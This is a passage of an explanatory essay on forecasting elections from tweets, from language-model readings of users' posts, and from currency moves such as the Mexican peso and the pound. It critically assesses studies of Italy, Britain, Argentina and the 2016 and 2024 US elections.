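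A later Italian study more closely resembled the American one. In December 2016, Italians voted on constitutional changes proposed by Renzi, by then prime minister, and rejected them by 59.1 to 40.9 percent. Bindi, Colombi and colleagues (2018), in *Political Discussion and Leanings on Twitter*, collected 6.9 million tweets from 266,437 users in the three months before the vote. At least three people labeled each of 1,150 sample tweets as pro-yes, pro-no, neutral or irrelevant. A program trained on these labels was right about half the time when it used only words, and 86 percent of the time when it used all the hashtags and the 200 most useful words.

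They scored each user as +1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (no clear stance), giving more weight to recent days, and averaged the scores. The weekly averages correlated with the polls at 0.888. The final Twitter average was −0.15 and the result was −0.12, while the last polls, from two and a half weeks before the vote, were at −0.07. Italian law bans publishing polls in the last two weeks of a campaign, so a signal that remains available then is useful.

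The match with the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Yes and no differed by 18 points among people who voted, and the researchers got −0.12 by counting the third of the electorate who did not vote as zeros. They also counted Twitter users with no clear stance as zeros, but there is no reason to expect the share of undecided users to equal the share of non-voters. If half of the users had no clear stance, an average of −0.15 would mean that the others were 65 to 35 against the changes, an error of about 6 points for each side. The size of the undecided group also depends on the settings for how quickly the program discounts a user's old tweets.

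Bovet and colleagues also tried their method on a race with more than two candidates, the French presidential election of 2017. In tweets collected from December 19, 2016 to January 31, 2017, they found three separate clusters of hashtags, for François Fillon, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon. They took this as a sign that the method can work with several parties. But they collected no tweets about Emmanuel Macron, who came first in the first round and won the presidency. They explained that the other three were the main confirmed candidates at the time, but Macron had announced his candidacy in November 2016. They estimated no vote shares in France, so the omission did not produce a wrong forecast, but it shows the same weakness as the German counts that left out the Pirate Party.

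The French test therefore checked whether the hashtags separate. *Why polls fail to predict elections* (2021) later reused the method with a third category in Argentina, this time to estimate voting intentions.

### Language models that read users' posts

The method needs enough people who express their opinions in hashtags. *Analysing Twitter Semantic Networks* (2020), which studied hashtag networks during Italy's 2018 election, found that only a small percentage of users put hashtags in their tweets. Since then, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed much of the need for hashtags because they can classify a post from written instructions, without a training set of labeled tweets.

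Large language models can detect attacks on political opponents in many languages. In *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models*, Hartman and Törnberg (2026) compared the judgments of two OpenAI models with those of native speakers and found close agreement in ten languages. They then used this approach on 18 million tweets by members of parliament in 19 countries. They studied how politicians campaign and did not try to forecast votes.

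A forecast can be wrong even when a program classifies posts correctly, if the people who wrote them are unlike voters in general. *PolitiSky24* (2025) is a collection of posts about the 2024 US election from Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter, with users' stances labeled by a language model. Users in the hand-checked part were strongly against Trump, who won the election.

Roberto Cerina of the University of Amsterdam and Raymond Duch of Oxford tried to correct for this in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026). They sampled accounts that had posted about the candidates before the 2020 US election. A language model estimated each user's age, sex and other personal characteristics, and how they would vote. Its estimates of the personal characteristics mostly matched those of human raters. The researchers then weighted the answers to match each state's population and added a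 correction for the bias of online samples. One risk of testing a model on an old election is that it may have learned the result if it was trained after the vote.

For the 2024 election, *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) avoided this problem by using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023. Cerina tested the method before the vote, publishing five polls during the campaign. For each poll, a program searched X for people who had posted in the previous week about the candidates or any popular topic. The model discarded organizations, bots and people outside the United States. It then read each remaining user's profile and recent posts and chose the most likely answers to a list of survey questions, including how the person had voted in 2020 and would vote in 2024. Cerina asked the model about the vote in four different wordings and took the majority answer.

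He then used a standard polling technique called multilevel regression and post-stratification. A model estimates how each type of person votes, such as white women in Ohio aged 45 to 54, in a certain income group, who voted for Biden. Each estimate is then weighted by the number of such people in the state. Because the model also uses data from similar people in other states, a sample of about a thousand people can produce estimates for every state.

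The final poll, from October 17 to 26, gave Trump a 65 percent chance of winning and picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada. But its estimates of the margin between Trump and Kamala Harris were typically off by 7.3 points, and by about 3 points in the seven swing states. Only 61 percent of the results fell inside ranges that should have contained 90 percent of them. In the states it shared with each pollster, Cerina's method had a smaller error than YouGov (by 1.1 points) and the *New York Times*/Siena poll (by 0.5), and a larger one than Emerson (by 1.4) and AtlasIntel (by 2.2).

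The 50 correct calls owe a lot to the 2020 results, which Cerina used in the quotas for choosing users, in one version of the instructions to the model and in the statistical model for each state. Repeating the 2020 winners would have been right in 45 of the 51 contests, since six states changed sides, all to Trump. In the final poll, the estimated national margin had moved 2.5 points toward Trump since 2020. Adding 2.5 points to Trump's 2020 margin in every state gives him five of those six, all but Michigan, and also gets 50 of 51 right. The posts may therefore have contributed little beyond an estimate of the national shift. The true shift was 5.9 points. The estimate implied that Harris would win the popular vote by about 2 points, but Trump won it by 1.5.

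The poll's largest errors came partly from the model's assumptions about people. Other polls showed the margin among Hispanic voters moving about 19 points toward Trump, while Cerina's showed a move of 1 point. He suggests that the model may have labeled right-leaning Hispanic users as white because they did not fit its stereotype, and he links this error to the miss in Nevada. Across all five polls, the method also overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s support by about 3.6 points. Kennedy had left the race and endorsed Trump in August 2024, but the model's training data ended while he was still a serious contender. Cerina kept this early version of GPT-4o partly because its training data could not include the election result, and partly because later versions too often refused to guess users' characteristics.

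Language models track opinion badly without users' posts. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined daily answers from nine versions of language models during the 2024 campaign about how favorably Americans viewed the candidates. All of them overestimated Harris's favorability, by 10 to 40 percent relative to the polls, and access to internet searches did not correct this. Errors for Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 percent. Cerina's method could have a similar bias when a user's posts contain no clue about politics, since the model still has to pick an answer. Running the same poll without the posts would show how much they contribute.

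Cerina also tested whether his five polls rose and fell with the polling average, as the Twitter trend had in 2016. At the national level, he put the chance that the two moved in the same direction at 18 percent. He considers the test inconclusive, since five polls of about a thousand users each are too noisy to show movements of a point or two.

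## Forecasts published before the vote in Britain in 2015 and Argentina in 2019

Cerina published his polls before Americans voted in 2024. Few researchers working with tweets had published forecasts before an election, but two teams had done so, one for Britain's general election of May 7, 2015, and the other for Argentina's presidential election of October 27, 2019.

### A seat forecast for Britain

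Each of Britain's 650 constituencies elects one member of Parliament, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In 2015 the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, governed in coalition with the Liberal Democrats. In *140 Characters to Victory?*, Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015) set out to build a simple forecasting method that others could improve. On November 28, 2014, they started collecting tweets that named a party or its leader. They had 13.9 million by March 9, 2015, when they calculated the forecast. The paper is dated May 6, the day before the vote.

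Software scored each tweet between −5 and +5 according to its emotional words. The researchers discarded tweets scoring below −1 and treated the rest as voting intentions. They also dropped tweets with more than one search term, because the software could not determine which one a tweet naming both Labour and Cameron praised or attacked. They added up the scores for each party and its leaders, so an enthusiastic tweet counted for more than a mild one. A party's share of the combined total became its predicted share of the vote.

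Some search words brought in unrelated tweets. Three people read a random sample of 1,000 and found that 78.9 percent of those containing "Labour" were about the party. Only 19.4 percent of those containing "Greens" were about the British Greens, and most were about the Australian Greens. The researchers therefore reduced both parties' scores. But in their published table, the Greens' combined score is lower than the score for their leaders alone, so the reduction seems to have affected unambiguous names such as Caroline Lucas too. Counting the leaders' scores in full would have raised the Greens' forecast from 2.3 percent to above 7 percent.

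To turn vote shares into seats, the researchers calculated the change in each party's share since 2010 and applied it equally in every constituency. In Halesowen and Rowley Regis, for example, the Conservatives had beaten Labour by 41.2 to 36.6 percent in 2010. Subtracting 6.8 points from the Conservatives and 0.7 from Labour gave Labour a win by 35.9 to 34.4 percent, but the Conservatives held the seat. The same calculation subtracted 18.6 points from the Liberal Democrats' 14.8 percent, leaving them with −3.8 percent.

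| Party | Share in 2010 (%) | Forecast share (%) | Actual share (%) | Forecast seats | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 36.1 | 29.3 | 36.9 | 285 | 330 |
| Labour | 29.0 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 306 | 232 |
| UKIP | 3.1 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Liberal Democrat | 23.0 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 21 | 8 |
| SNP | 1.7 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 9 | 56 |
| Green | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1 | 1 |

Burnap and colleagues predicted that no party would win a majority and that Labour would be the largest party, but the Conservatives won a majority. The mean absolute error in their vote shares for six parties was 5.1 points, compared with 5.4 if the 2010 result is used as the forecast. They correctly predicted the fall of the Liberal Democrats and the rise of UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the European Union, but their forecast of UKIP's vote share was almost twice the actual figure.

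The polls also missed the Conservative win. The final ones put the Conservatives and Labour level at about 34 percent each, though they had UKIP almost exactly right. Their average error for the five parties that stood throughout Britain was under 2 points, compared with over 5 for the Twitter forecast. Polls from early March, when the researchers made their forecast, gave similar figures to the final ones.

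The forecast depended heavily on the choice to combine sentiment toward parties with sentiment toward their leaders. The Conservatives had 11 percent of the positive sentiment toward parties but 40 percent of the positive sentiment toward leaders, because people wrote about Cameron far more than about his party. UKIP had 28 percent for the party and 14 percent for its leader. Using leaders alone would have brought the forecast closer to the result for both the Conservatives and UKIP, but would have put Labour at only 19 percent. The researchers could not have known in March which combination would work.

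They acknowledged in the paper that their forecast gave the Scottish National Party (SNP) too few seats. They blamed missing location data, since only about 1 percent of tweets can be placed precisely. But the SNP stands only in Scotland, so they could have assigned its votes there without that data. Scotland cast about 9.5 percent of the votes in 2015, so the forecast national share of 9.2 percent would have meant that nearly every Scottish voter chose the SNP. Assigning those votes to Scotland would have given the party all 59 Scottish seats, much closer to the 56 it won, even though the forecast vote share was about twice the actual figure.

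### Hidden votes in Argentina's primary

Argentina's parties all hold their primaries on the same day, and voting is compulsory. In 2019 each of the two main alliances had only one presidential candidate, so the August 11 primary was in effect an early test of the October election. The center-right president, Mauricio Macri, faced the center-left Alberto Fernández, whose running mate, former president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, faced corruption allegations. Polls in late June and July had Alberto Fernández 1 to 8 points ahead, and Elypsis's final poll had Macri a point ahead. Fernández won the primary by 16 points, and Argentine markets collapsed. El Cronista reported the final count as 47.78 to 31.79 percent.

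*Why polls fail to predict elections* examines the miss using data from Elypsis, where co-author Luciano Cohan had run the polls. The firm had reached people through automated calls to landlines and had recruited volunteers on Facebook. Few respondents were under 30, and weighting works poorly when a group is nearly absent from the sample. The largest group was women aged 51 to 65, who strongly favored Macri.

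Elypsis had also questioned the same 1,900 people before and after the primary. About 18 percent reported a different vote from the one they had announced. The table compares what people said before the primary with how they said they had voted.

| Answer before the primary | Voted for Fernández (%) | Voted for Macri (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández | 91 | 2 | 8 |
| Macri | 6 | 83 | 11 |
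| Roberto Lavagna, who came third | 19 | 9 | 72 |
| Unknown or others | 53 | 11 | 36 |

Fernández gained more from these changes than Macri did. Suppose a poll has Macri on 38 percent, Fernández on 37 and minor candidates on 15, with 10 percent stating no choice. If the minor candidates' supporters moved as Lavagna's did, and everyone else moved as in the table, Fernández would win by about 44 to 35. The researchers estimate that hidden votes could account for up to 10 points of the error. This is the best evidence for their view that forecasters need something other than polls.

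The researchers attribute the changes mainly to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. In their view, people were embarrassed to tell a pollster that they would vote for a ticket that included the former president, Fernández de Kirchner. But at least some of the change looks more like late decisions than hidden support for her, and the researchers accept that some people may have decided late. Only 20 percent of those whose answers changed had a positive view of her, compared with 45 percent of the others, and 35 percent had no opinion of Alberto Fernández or would not give one, compared with 8 percent. A third of people aged 16 to 30 reported a different vote, compared with only about one in ten in the older groups. Some respondents may also have claimed afterwards to have backed the winner, as people often do in surveys.

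Voters who decide late and voters who hide their preference can cause the same error in a poll, but they affect a forecast from tweets differently. Tweets might reveal a settled preference that people concealed only when asked, but tweets from the spring could not show how people who were still undecided would vote in August. Tweets are also public, unlike answers to a pollster, so a person embarrassed by a preference has even more reason to keep it off Twitter.

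### Two ways of counting a user's tweets

Hernán Makse, who had worked with Bovet on the 2016 US study, and Zhenkun Zhou applied a similar method to Argentina, training a program on tweets with partisan hashtags. *Artificial intelligence for elections* (Zhou and Makse, 2019) analyzed 45 million tweets from 2 million users, collected since March. The paper is dated October 24, three days before the presidential vote.

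They counted supporters in two ways. The *instantaneous* count uses only tweets from the last 14 days and assigns each user to the candidate favored by most of their classified tweets. The *cumulative* count does the same with all the user's tweets since March. On August 11, someone who had posted 30 tweets for Fernández in April and five for Macri in early August would be a Macri supporter in the instantaneous count and a Fernández supporter in the cumulative count. Someone who posted once in April and then lost interest appears only in the cumulative count.

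Just before the primary, the instantaneous count had Fernández about 7 points ahead, while the cumulative count matched his actual lead of 16 points. Zhou and Makse conclude that a long window is better for predicting the vote, though a short one is better for predicting the polls. They argue that pollsters question different people each week, whereas Twitter lets researchers follow the same users for months.

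The American data suggest the opposite. When Bovet's team counted each user once over the whole 2016 campaign, Clinton's share was further from the result than it was in the daily average. A long window gives more weight to people who tweet rarely, and whether this brings the count closer to the electorate depends on who those people are.

The paper gives no sign that Zhou and Makse published the 16-point figure before the primary, so it is an after-the-fact fit. According to the supplement to the 2021 paper, the team chose March 1 as the starting date because it gave the smallest error against the primary result, 1.0 point, compared with 1.1 from April, 2.1 from May, and between 3.3 and 4.2 from June, July or August. The team chose the 14-day window because it agreed best with the polls, though the correlation was only 0.46.

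Using the primary to choose the settings for October is legitimate, since anyone could have done it before the October vote. But the October result is then the only test of the method.

### The forecast for October 27

Zhou and Makse predicted 47.5 percent for Fernández, 30.9 for Macri and 21.6 for others. The day after the vote, the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Alberto Fernández will be the new President of Argentina* (2019) reported a partial count of 48 percent for Fernández and 40 for Macri. The final result was 48.24 to 40.28, and Fernández avoided a runoff because he had more than 45 percent.

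The table compares the forecast with the result of the primary and with a poll of 3,000 people by the firm Opinaia, dated September 30. Official percentages include blank votes for the primary but not for October, so the table excludes blank votes from both. It also excludes poll respondents who named no candidate.

| | Fernández (%) | Macri (%) | Others (%) | Lead (points) | Mean absolute error (points) |
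|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on October 27 | 48.2 | 40.3 | 11.5 | 8.0 | |
| Zhou and Makse | 47.5 | 30.9 | 21.6 | 16.6 | 6.7 |
| Primary result repeated | 49.5 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 4.9 |
| Opinaia poll | 52.2 | 32.6 | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.1 |

The Twitter forecast correctly picked Fernández as the winner and missed his share by less than a point, but it missed Macri's share by 9.4 points and the lead by 8.6. Opinaia's error on the lead was larger, and most other late polls also had Fernández ahead by more than ten points, so the pollsters did no better at predicting Macri's recovery. But using the primary result as the forecast would have given the same lead as the forecast from 45 million tweets, and more accurate vote shares.

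The cumulative count could not easily have moved away from the primary result, because by late October it included almost eight months of tweets. A user who had strongly backed one candidate in the spring would have had to post many tweets for the other to be counted as switching. Zhou and Makse acknowledge that the count is "quite static". They tried other starting dates and found that the October predictions all clustered around the primary result, which they took as a sign of stability. But turnout rose between August and October, and Macri gained 2.7 million votes while Fernández gained 0.7 million.

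Part of the error comes from the "others" category. It combined *undecided* users, who had tweeted equally for Fernández and Macri, with *unclassified* users, who had mentioned the candidates without showing a preference for either, so it did not measure support for Lavagna and the minor candidates. In the primary, minor candidates and blank votes made up about 20 percent, so the category happened to be about the right size. In October it was almost twice the correct size.

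Leaving this category out reduces the error but does not remove it. Of the users assigned to one of the two main candidates, 60.6 percent were assigned to Fernández, but he won 54.5 percent of the votes cast for the two. In the primary, his share of the two-candidate vote had been 60.0 percent.

### Three models after the result

In the 2021 paper, Zhou, Makse and three colleagues revised the method. They reported 110 million tweets from 6.3 million users, more than twice the earlier totals, although the search terms were the same and the period was only three days longer. The program left a tweet unclassified unless it estimated at least about a two-thirds probability that the tweet supported one side, which avoids assigning neutral tweets to a side.

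The researchers sorted users into loyalty classes. "Ultra loyal" users, who had tweeted for only one candidate, made up about 33 percent of users for Fernández and 20 percent for Macri. The researchers used the last ten tweets of the other supporters, who had mostly tweeted for one candidate, to classify them as having stayed, switched or become undecided. These classes identify people who have recently changed sides, but the models still use the static count, which treats a user who mostly tweeted for Fernández as his supporter even if the last ten tweets favored Macri. The classes therefore describe the electorate on Twitter without making the forecast more responsive.

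The three models differ in how they treat everyone else. One relies on *homophily*, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. If most of the accounts linked to an undecided user by retweets support Macri, the model counts that user for Macri.

| Model | Treatment of users with no clear preference | Fernández (%) | Macri (%) | Others (%) | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
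| Model 1 | All counted as others | 45.9 | 32.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 |
| Model 2 | Undecided users assigned by homophily | 49.1 | 34.0 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| Model 3 | Model 2, reweighted to the census | 48.9 | 39.6 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

To reweight the sample, the researchers removed users outside Argentina and estimated the age and sex of more than 400,000 people by using facial recognition software on their profile pictures. They calculated each candidate's support within eight groups, defined by sex and four age ranges, and weighted each group by its share of the population. For example, if 70 percent of users but only 35 percent of the population were young, and Fernández had the support of 60 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old, his unweighted share would be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 percent, and his reweighted share would be 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 47 percent.

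Both steps are sensible, and a forecaster could have justified them before the vote. Model 3 also put Fernández almost 18 points ahead in the primary and 9 points ahead in October, capturing the drop in his lead that the polls missed. The paper calls it the best fit to the real data and says it outperformed traditional polls.

The comparison with the polls is unfair because the pollsters had to publish before they knew the result. Model 1 had the same average error as the forecast that Zhou and Makse actually published. The predictions for Macri ranged from 32.5 to 39.6 percent, and before October 27 nobody could have known that the highest would be the most accurate. Averaging the three models would have given an error of 3.4 points, which is smaller than the error from repeating the primary result but nearly seven times that of Model 3.

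Choosing the method that came closest can make it look much more accurate than it is, even if all the methods are equally good. Suppose three methods each miss by 5 points on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The closest of the three will miss by only about 2 points on average, but in the next election the same method will again miss by about 5 on average. Model 3 may be better than the others, but its half-point error does not show by how much.

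The researchers may also have had more than three models to choose from. The January 2021 preprint of *Why polls fail to predict elections* describes an average over five models but lists only three. It also defines Model 3 differently from the published version, applying homophily to the unclassified users as well and not reweighting to the census. Yet the percentages for all three categories are exactly the same in both versions. Two such different procedures are unlikely to produce identical percentages, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

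The researchers estimated Model 3's average error at 0.53 points by varying the starting date. This estimate reflects only the effect of the starting date, not the much larger differences between the models. They published their data and code, so another team could fix Model 3's settings, run it on a later election and publish the forecast before the vote.

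## The Mexican peso and the pound as signs of who will win

Unlike people who tweet about an election, currency traders can lose a lot of money if they misjudge it, so they have a reason to look for good information and to bet against a price they think is wrong. During the 2016 US campaign, many investors and journalists treated the Mexican peso as a gauge of Donald Trump's chances. Trump had promised to build a border wall, to leave NAFTA (the free trade agreement with Mexico and Canada) and to put a 35 percent tariff on Mexican goods. The United States bought about 80 percent of Mexico's exports, according to City AM's *Why Donald Trump should be closely watching the Mexican peso*, so traders expected the peso to fall if Trump won.

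### From an exchange rate to a probability

Before the vote, traders have in mind one exchange rate for each possible winner. Today's rate should be an average of these, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Let S be today's rate in pesos per dollar and p the chance that Trump wins. T is the rate traders expect if he wins, and C is the rate they expect if Hillary Clinton wins. Then

S = p × T + (1 − p) × C

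and solving for the probability gives

p = (S − C) / (T − C)

Suppose a dollar costs 18.6 pesos, and traders expect it to cost 21 if Trump wins and 18 if Clinton wins. Trump's implied probability is (18.6 − 18) / (21 − 18), or 20 percent. If traders instead expect 17.5 under Clinton, it is (18.6 − 17.5) / (21 − 17.5), or 31 percent, so the estimate depends on guesses about what traders expect.

| Today's rate | Expected if Clinton wins | Expected if Trump wins | Implied chance of a Trump win (%) |
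|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6 | 18 | 21 | 20 |
| 18.6 | 17.5 | 21 | 31 |
| 18.6 | 18 | 24 | 10 |
| 18.6 | 17.5 | 20 | 44 |

The equation has three unknowns and the exchange rate supplies only one number, so a forecaster has to use other sources to estimate two of the unknowns. Small changes in those estimates change the answer a lot. The choice of units also has a small effect, since averaging dollars per peso instead of pesos per dollar changes the first answer from 20 to 23 percent.

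Changes in the rate are easier to interpret than its level. T and C probably stay about the same over a few hours, so a forecaster who knows the gap between them can estimate the change in p by dividing the change in the rate by the gap. If the dollar rises from 18.6 to 18.9 pesos and the gap is 3 pesos, Trump's chance has risen by 10 percentage points.

Some traders sell pesos as insurance. A company with factories in Mexico may do so even if it thinks Trump will probably lose, because a Trump win would hurt it badly. This selling weakens the peso, so the chance of a Trump win implied by the exchange rate is higher than the chance traders believe he has.

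### The peso during the 2016 campaign

The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used the same equation in the other direction. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2016), in *What do financial markets think of the 2016 election?*, took the probability from a betting market and worked out the gap between the two outcomes:

gap = change in price ÷ change in probability

They derived the equation for the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies' shares, using two hypothetical contracts. One pays the value of the index in December if Clinton wins and nothing otherwise, and the other does the same if Trump wins. Owning both is the same as owning an ordinary contract on the index, so the two together must cost as much as that contract, or traders could make a profit without risk.

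The main test was the first presidential debate, on September 26, which most viewers thought Clinton won. Between 9 and 11 p.m., her chance of winning the election rose from 63 to 69 percent on Betfair, a British betting exchange, and S&P 500 contracts rose by 0.71 percent. Traders therefore seemed to think that shares would be worth about 12 percent more under Clinton than under Trump (0.71 percent divided by 0.06).

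The strength of this design is its short window. Over a whole campaign, the economy and the election affect each other, and other events affect both, so comparing prices with odds can't separate these effects. On a Monday night, almost nothing else happens in financial markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz checked every Monday evening since January 2010 and found that the index made a larger move on only 1.2 percent of those evenings.

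The peso rose more than any other currency during the debate. It was up 2.1 percent afterwards, according to Marketplace (2016). Wolfers and Zitzewitz's method implies that the peso would be worth nearly 30 percent more under Clinton than under Trump, meaning it would lose about 25 percent of its value if Trump won.

With this gap, a forecaster could turn later moves of the peso into changes in the odds. Gandel (2016) reported in *The Market's Best Indicator Isn't Sure Who Won the Presidential Debate* that after the third debate, on October 19, the peso rose less than a third as much as it had after the second. That would be a gain of at most about two points for Clinton. But the gap itself came from Betfair's odds, and anyone who had those odds to calibrate the peso with could simply have read them. The Twitter trend of the same year likewise needed calibration on polls.

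On Friday, October 7, the *Washington Post* published a recording in which Trump boasted of sexually assaulting women. The timing allows a rough check, because trading in currencies and share contracts stopped for the weekend soon afterwards while betting continued. By Sunday evening, Betfair's odds of a Republican president had fallen from 26.3 to 18 percent. On Saturday, Econbrowser's *Elections and Asset Prices* (2016) plotted the peso beside the odds in the University of Iowa's market and predicted that the peso would jump on Monday if the odds stayed where they were.

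*Trump Trouble Lifts Mexico's Peso as China's Yuan Hits a 6-Year Low* (Toh, 2016) reported that the peso jumped by as much as 2 percent before giving up some of the gain. If the peso's value differed by 30 percent depending on who won, a change of 8.3 points in the odds would predict a rise of about 2.5 percent, so the size is about right. But traders were also reacting to the second debate, held on Sunday night, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought the weekend too noisy to confirm or refute their estimates. For a forecaster, the order of events matters more than the size of the jump, because here the odds moved first and predicted the change in the peso.

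The peso also moved with other campaign news. In September, Clinton fell ill with pneumonia and the peso dropped to its lowest level in two and a half months, according to The Week's *The Mexican peso's value is inversely related to Donald Trump's campaign success*. Such episodes are easy to pick out afterwards, so a study of every day in the campaign is better evidence. Beard, Kim and Stern (2017), in *Is good news for Donald Trump bad news for the Peso?*, controlled for other factors that move exchange rates and found that a rise in Trump's chance of winning had a statistically significant and economically meaningful effect on the peso's exchange rate, but only in the short run.

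These studies make a good case that election news moved the peso in 2016. But they estimate how the peso responds to the odds, and a forecaster needs to know whether the peso provides information that the odds don't. It might, since far more money is traded in pesos than in election bets. City AM puts peso trading at about 135 billion dollars a day, whereas Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe political betting markets as thinly traded. However, none of this work shows the peso moving before the odds or correcting a mistake in them.

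### After the votes of 2016 and 2024

When Trump won, the peso lost more than 14 percent in one day, according to Mizuho's *The Mexican Peso* (2017). Traders had correctly expected it to fall if he won, but like most pollsters and bettors, they had expected him to lose, so the peso was no better than the polls at predicting the result.

The size of the fall alone is also not enough to infer the odds traders gave Trump. Suppose a Trump win made the peso worth 25 percent less than a Clinton win would have, and traders gave Trump a 20 percent chance, close to Betfair's figure a month earlier. The peso should then have fallen by about 21 percent. The 14 percent fall fits a 25 percent gap only if traders gave Trump about a 51 percent chance, which is hard to believe. If they gave him a 20 percent chance, the gap was only about 17 percent. Nobody can know the correct gap, because Clinton did not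 become president.

The method failed more visibly with share prices. Four separate events during the campaign had pointed to an 11 percent fall in the S&P 500 if Trump won, a forecast of prices rather than votes. Zitzewitz described the research for a general audience in *The stock market doesn’t like the idea of a Trump presidency* on November 7, the day before the vote. Stock futures did fall on election night, but by the end of the next day they had more than recovered. In *The "Standard Error" of Event Studies* (2018), the two economists called the election a stark warning about their own method. After Trump won, traders changed their minds about what his presidency was worth, and no study of the campaign could have measured that.

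The peso changed more slowly. It lost more than 16 percent between the election and the inauguration in January 2017 and then began to recover, according to AS/COA's *Jorge Suárez-Vélez on the Mexican Economy in the Trump Era*. It recovered partly because traders realized that World Trade Organization rules would limit US tariffs even without NAFTA. By late March it was nearly back to its level at the time of the vote (Niepelt 2017, *MXN/USD*). In the formula, T had moved back toward its starting point within five months.

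In 2024 Trump again threatened large tariffs, and the peso again weakened as the vote approached. Mexico News Daily's *Peso briefly slips to over 20 to the dollar* (2024) reported that the dollar reached 20.05 pesos one day in late October before closing at 19.97. Analysts blamed Trump's improved chances of winning, along with the prospect of slower US interest rate cuts, a weaker Chinese economy and a dispute over Mexico's courts. President Claudia Sheinbaum was defying a judge's order over a reform under which voters would elect all judges. The dollar had cost only about 17 pesos before Mexico's own elections in June, which gave Sheinbaum's party the votes to pass that reform.

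A forecaster who expected 17 pesos to the dollar if Kamala Harris won and 21 if Trump won would have put Trump's chance at 74 percent. But if the court reform had already weakened the peso for good, so that a Harris win would bring the rate back only to 19, the estimate would have been 49 percent. Choosing between 17 and 19 requires a judgment about Mexican politics, not American voters.

After Trump won, the peso fell about 3 percent overnight and regained most of the loss within a day. In January 2026, a year into his second term, a dollar cost 17.65 pesos, according to Mexico News Daily. That was much less than on the Monday before the vote, and an assumed rate of 21 would have been far too high.

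### When currencies gave the wrong sign

On June 24, 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the peso fell by almost 4 percent, though Mexico trades little with Britain. By the 25 percent estimate, a fall of that size would mean that Trump's chances rose 16 points in one day. A simpler explanation is that frightened traders sold pesos, although some people did see the British vote as a good omen for Trump. The peso is easy to buy and sell, so investors who hold assets in countries such as Turkey or Brazil sell it to protect themselves against bad news anywhere. A forecaster watching only the peso would mistake many such days for election news.

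The 2020 election is a harder case for the method because the link that Beard and colleagues found changed direction. Kim and Kim (2021), in *U.S. Presidential Election Polls and the Economic Prospects of China and Mexico*, compared the daily odds of Trump and Joe Biden on PredictIt, a small betting market, with the peso and the Chinese yuan. A simple plot showed no clear relationship. They then used a model that predicts each day's odds, exchange rate, share prices and default risk from recent values of all of them, and traced what usually followed an unexpected rise in a candidate's odds. When Trump's odds rose, the peso gained at first and later fell for a long time. When Biden's odds rose, the peso fell from the beginning, and the effect faded after about 12 weeks.

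Kim and Kim suggest that good news for the candidate of the party in power calms markets at first because it promises continuity. The pandemic may be a better explanation for the Biden result. Biden's odds rose sharply in March 2020, after a string of primary wins, just as the pandemic caused the peso to collapse. The model controls for the dollar's value against other currencies, but that may not be enough in a panic. The confidence ranges also use a single standard deviation, which makes effects look more certain than the usual 95 percent range would.

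Quinn (2020), in *Traders are dusting off a Trump currency trade from the 2016 election*, described investors who were buying Mexican pesos and selling Russian rubles because they expected Biden to win. They reasoned that Trump wanted good relations with Russia, while Biden would impose harsher sanctions. In the three months to early October, the peso had risen by more than 6 percent and the ruble had fallen by almost 8 percent. Biden won the election.

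The ruble's fall had other causes, though. Oil prices had dropped, Russian interest rate cuts had made ruble bonds less attractive, and Western governments were considering new sanctions after the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Oil had also been rising when the ruble rose in 2016. It was unclear, too, whether a Trump win would be good for the ruble, since his administration had imposed or expanded sanctions on Russia 46 times, more than any before it. When investors disagree about which candidate helps a currency, its price can't show who is ahead. A fund manager who had bought rubles and sold pesos in 2016 told Quinn that the 2020 election was too unpredictable to trade on.

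The pound in the 2016 referendum should have been the easiest case, because it was widely expected to fall if Britain voted to leave, and the vote dominated trading in it. When voting ended on June 23, the pound was worth about 1.50 dollars because traders expected Remain to win. If they thought it would be worth 1.52 after a Remain vote and 1.33 after a Leave vote, the implied chance of Leave was about 11 percent. Leave won with 51.9 percent of the vote.

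The pound was also slow to reflect the votes as officials announced them. Shortly after midnight, Sunderland reported a much larger Leave majority than forecasters had expected there if the national vote was close. The pound dropped sharply but did not reach $1.33 until about dawn. The economists Tom Auld and Oliver Linton later built a model that updated the expected national result after each local count, and compared it with prices through the night. They found that both the pound and Betfair's odds lagged behind the counts, the pound by more.

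In August 2019, traders in Argentina relied on polls that shared an error. On Friday, August 9, two days before the primary, Argentine shares rose by about 8 percent as investors grew confident that President Mauricio Macri was close behind Alberto Fernández or even ahead of him. Fernández won by 16 points, and the polls had missed both late and hidden support for him. On Monday the main share index fell by 38 percent and the peso lost about 15 percent. Friday's rise added no information about voters to what the polls had shown, and it would have made a forecaster more confident in the wrong result.

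Something similar happened in Brazil's presidential election of October 2026. The right-wing senator Flávio Bolsonaro led after the first round, which set off a rally in Brazilian assets that drew in billions of dollars from abroad (Gestión, *Inesperada victoria de Lula obliga a Wall Street a replantear sus apuestas*, 2026). But President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the runoff on October 25 with 51.79 percent of the valid votes (EconoTimes, *Brazilian Real Futures Fall 9.97% After Lula Wins Runoff*, 2026). The next day the main share index fell 13.88 percent and the dollar rose 8.79 percent against the real (Fernández, *Brazil Stocks Plunge 13.88% After Lula Win*, 2026).

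### Contracts that pay on the result

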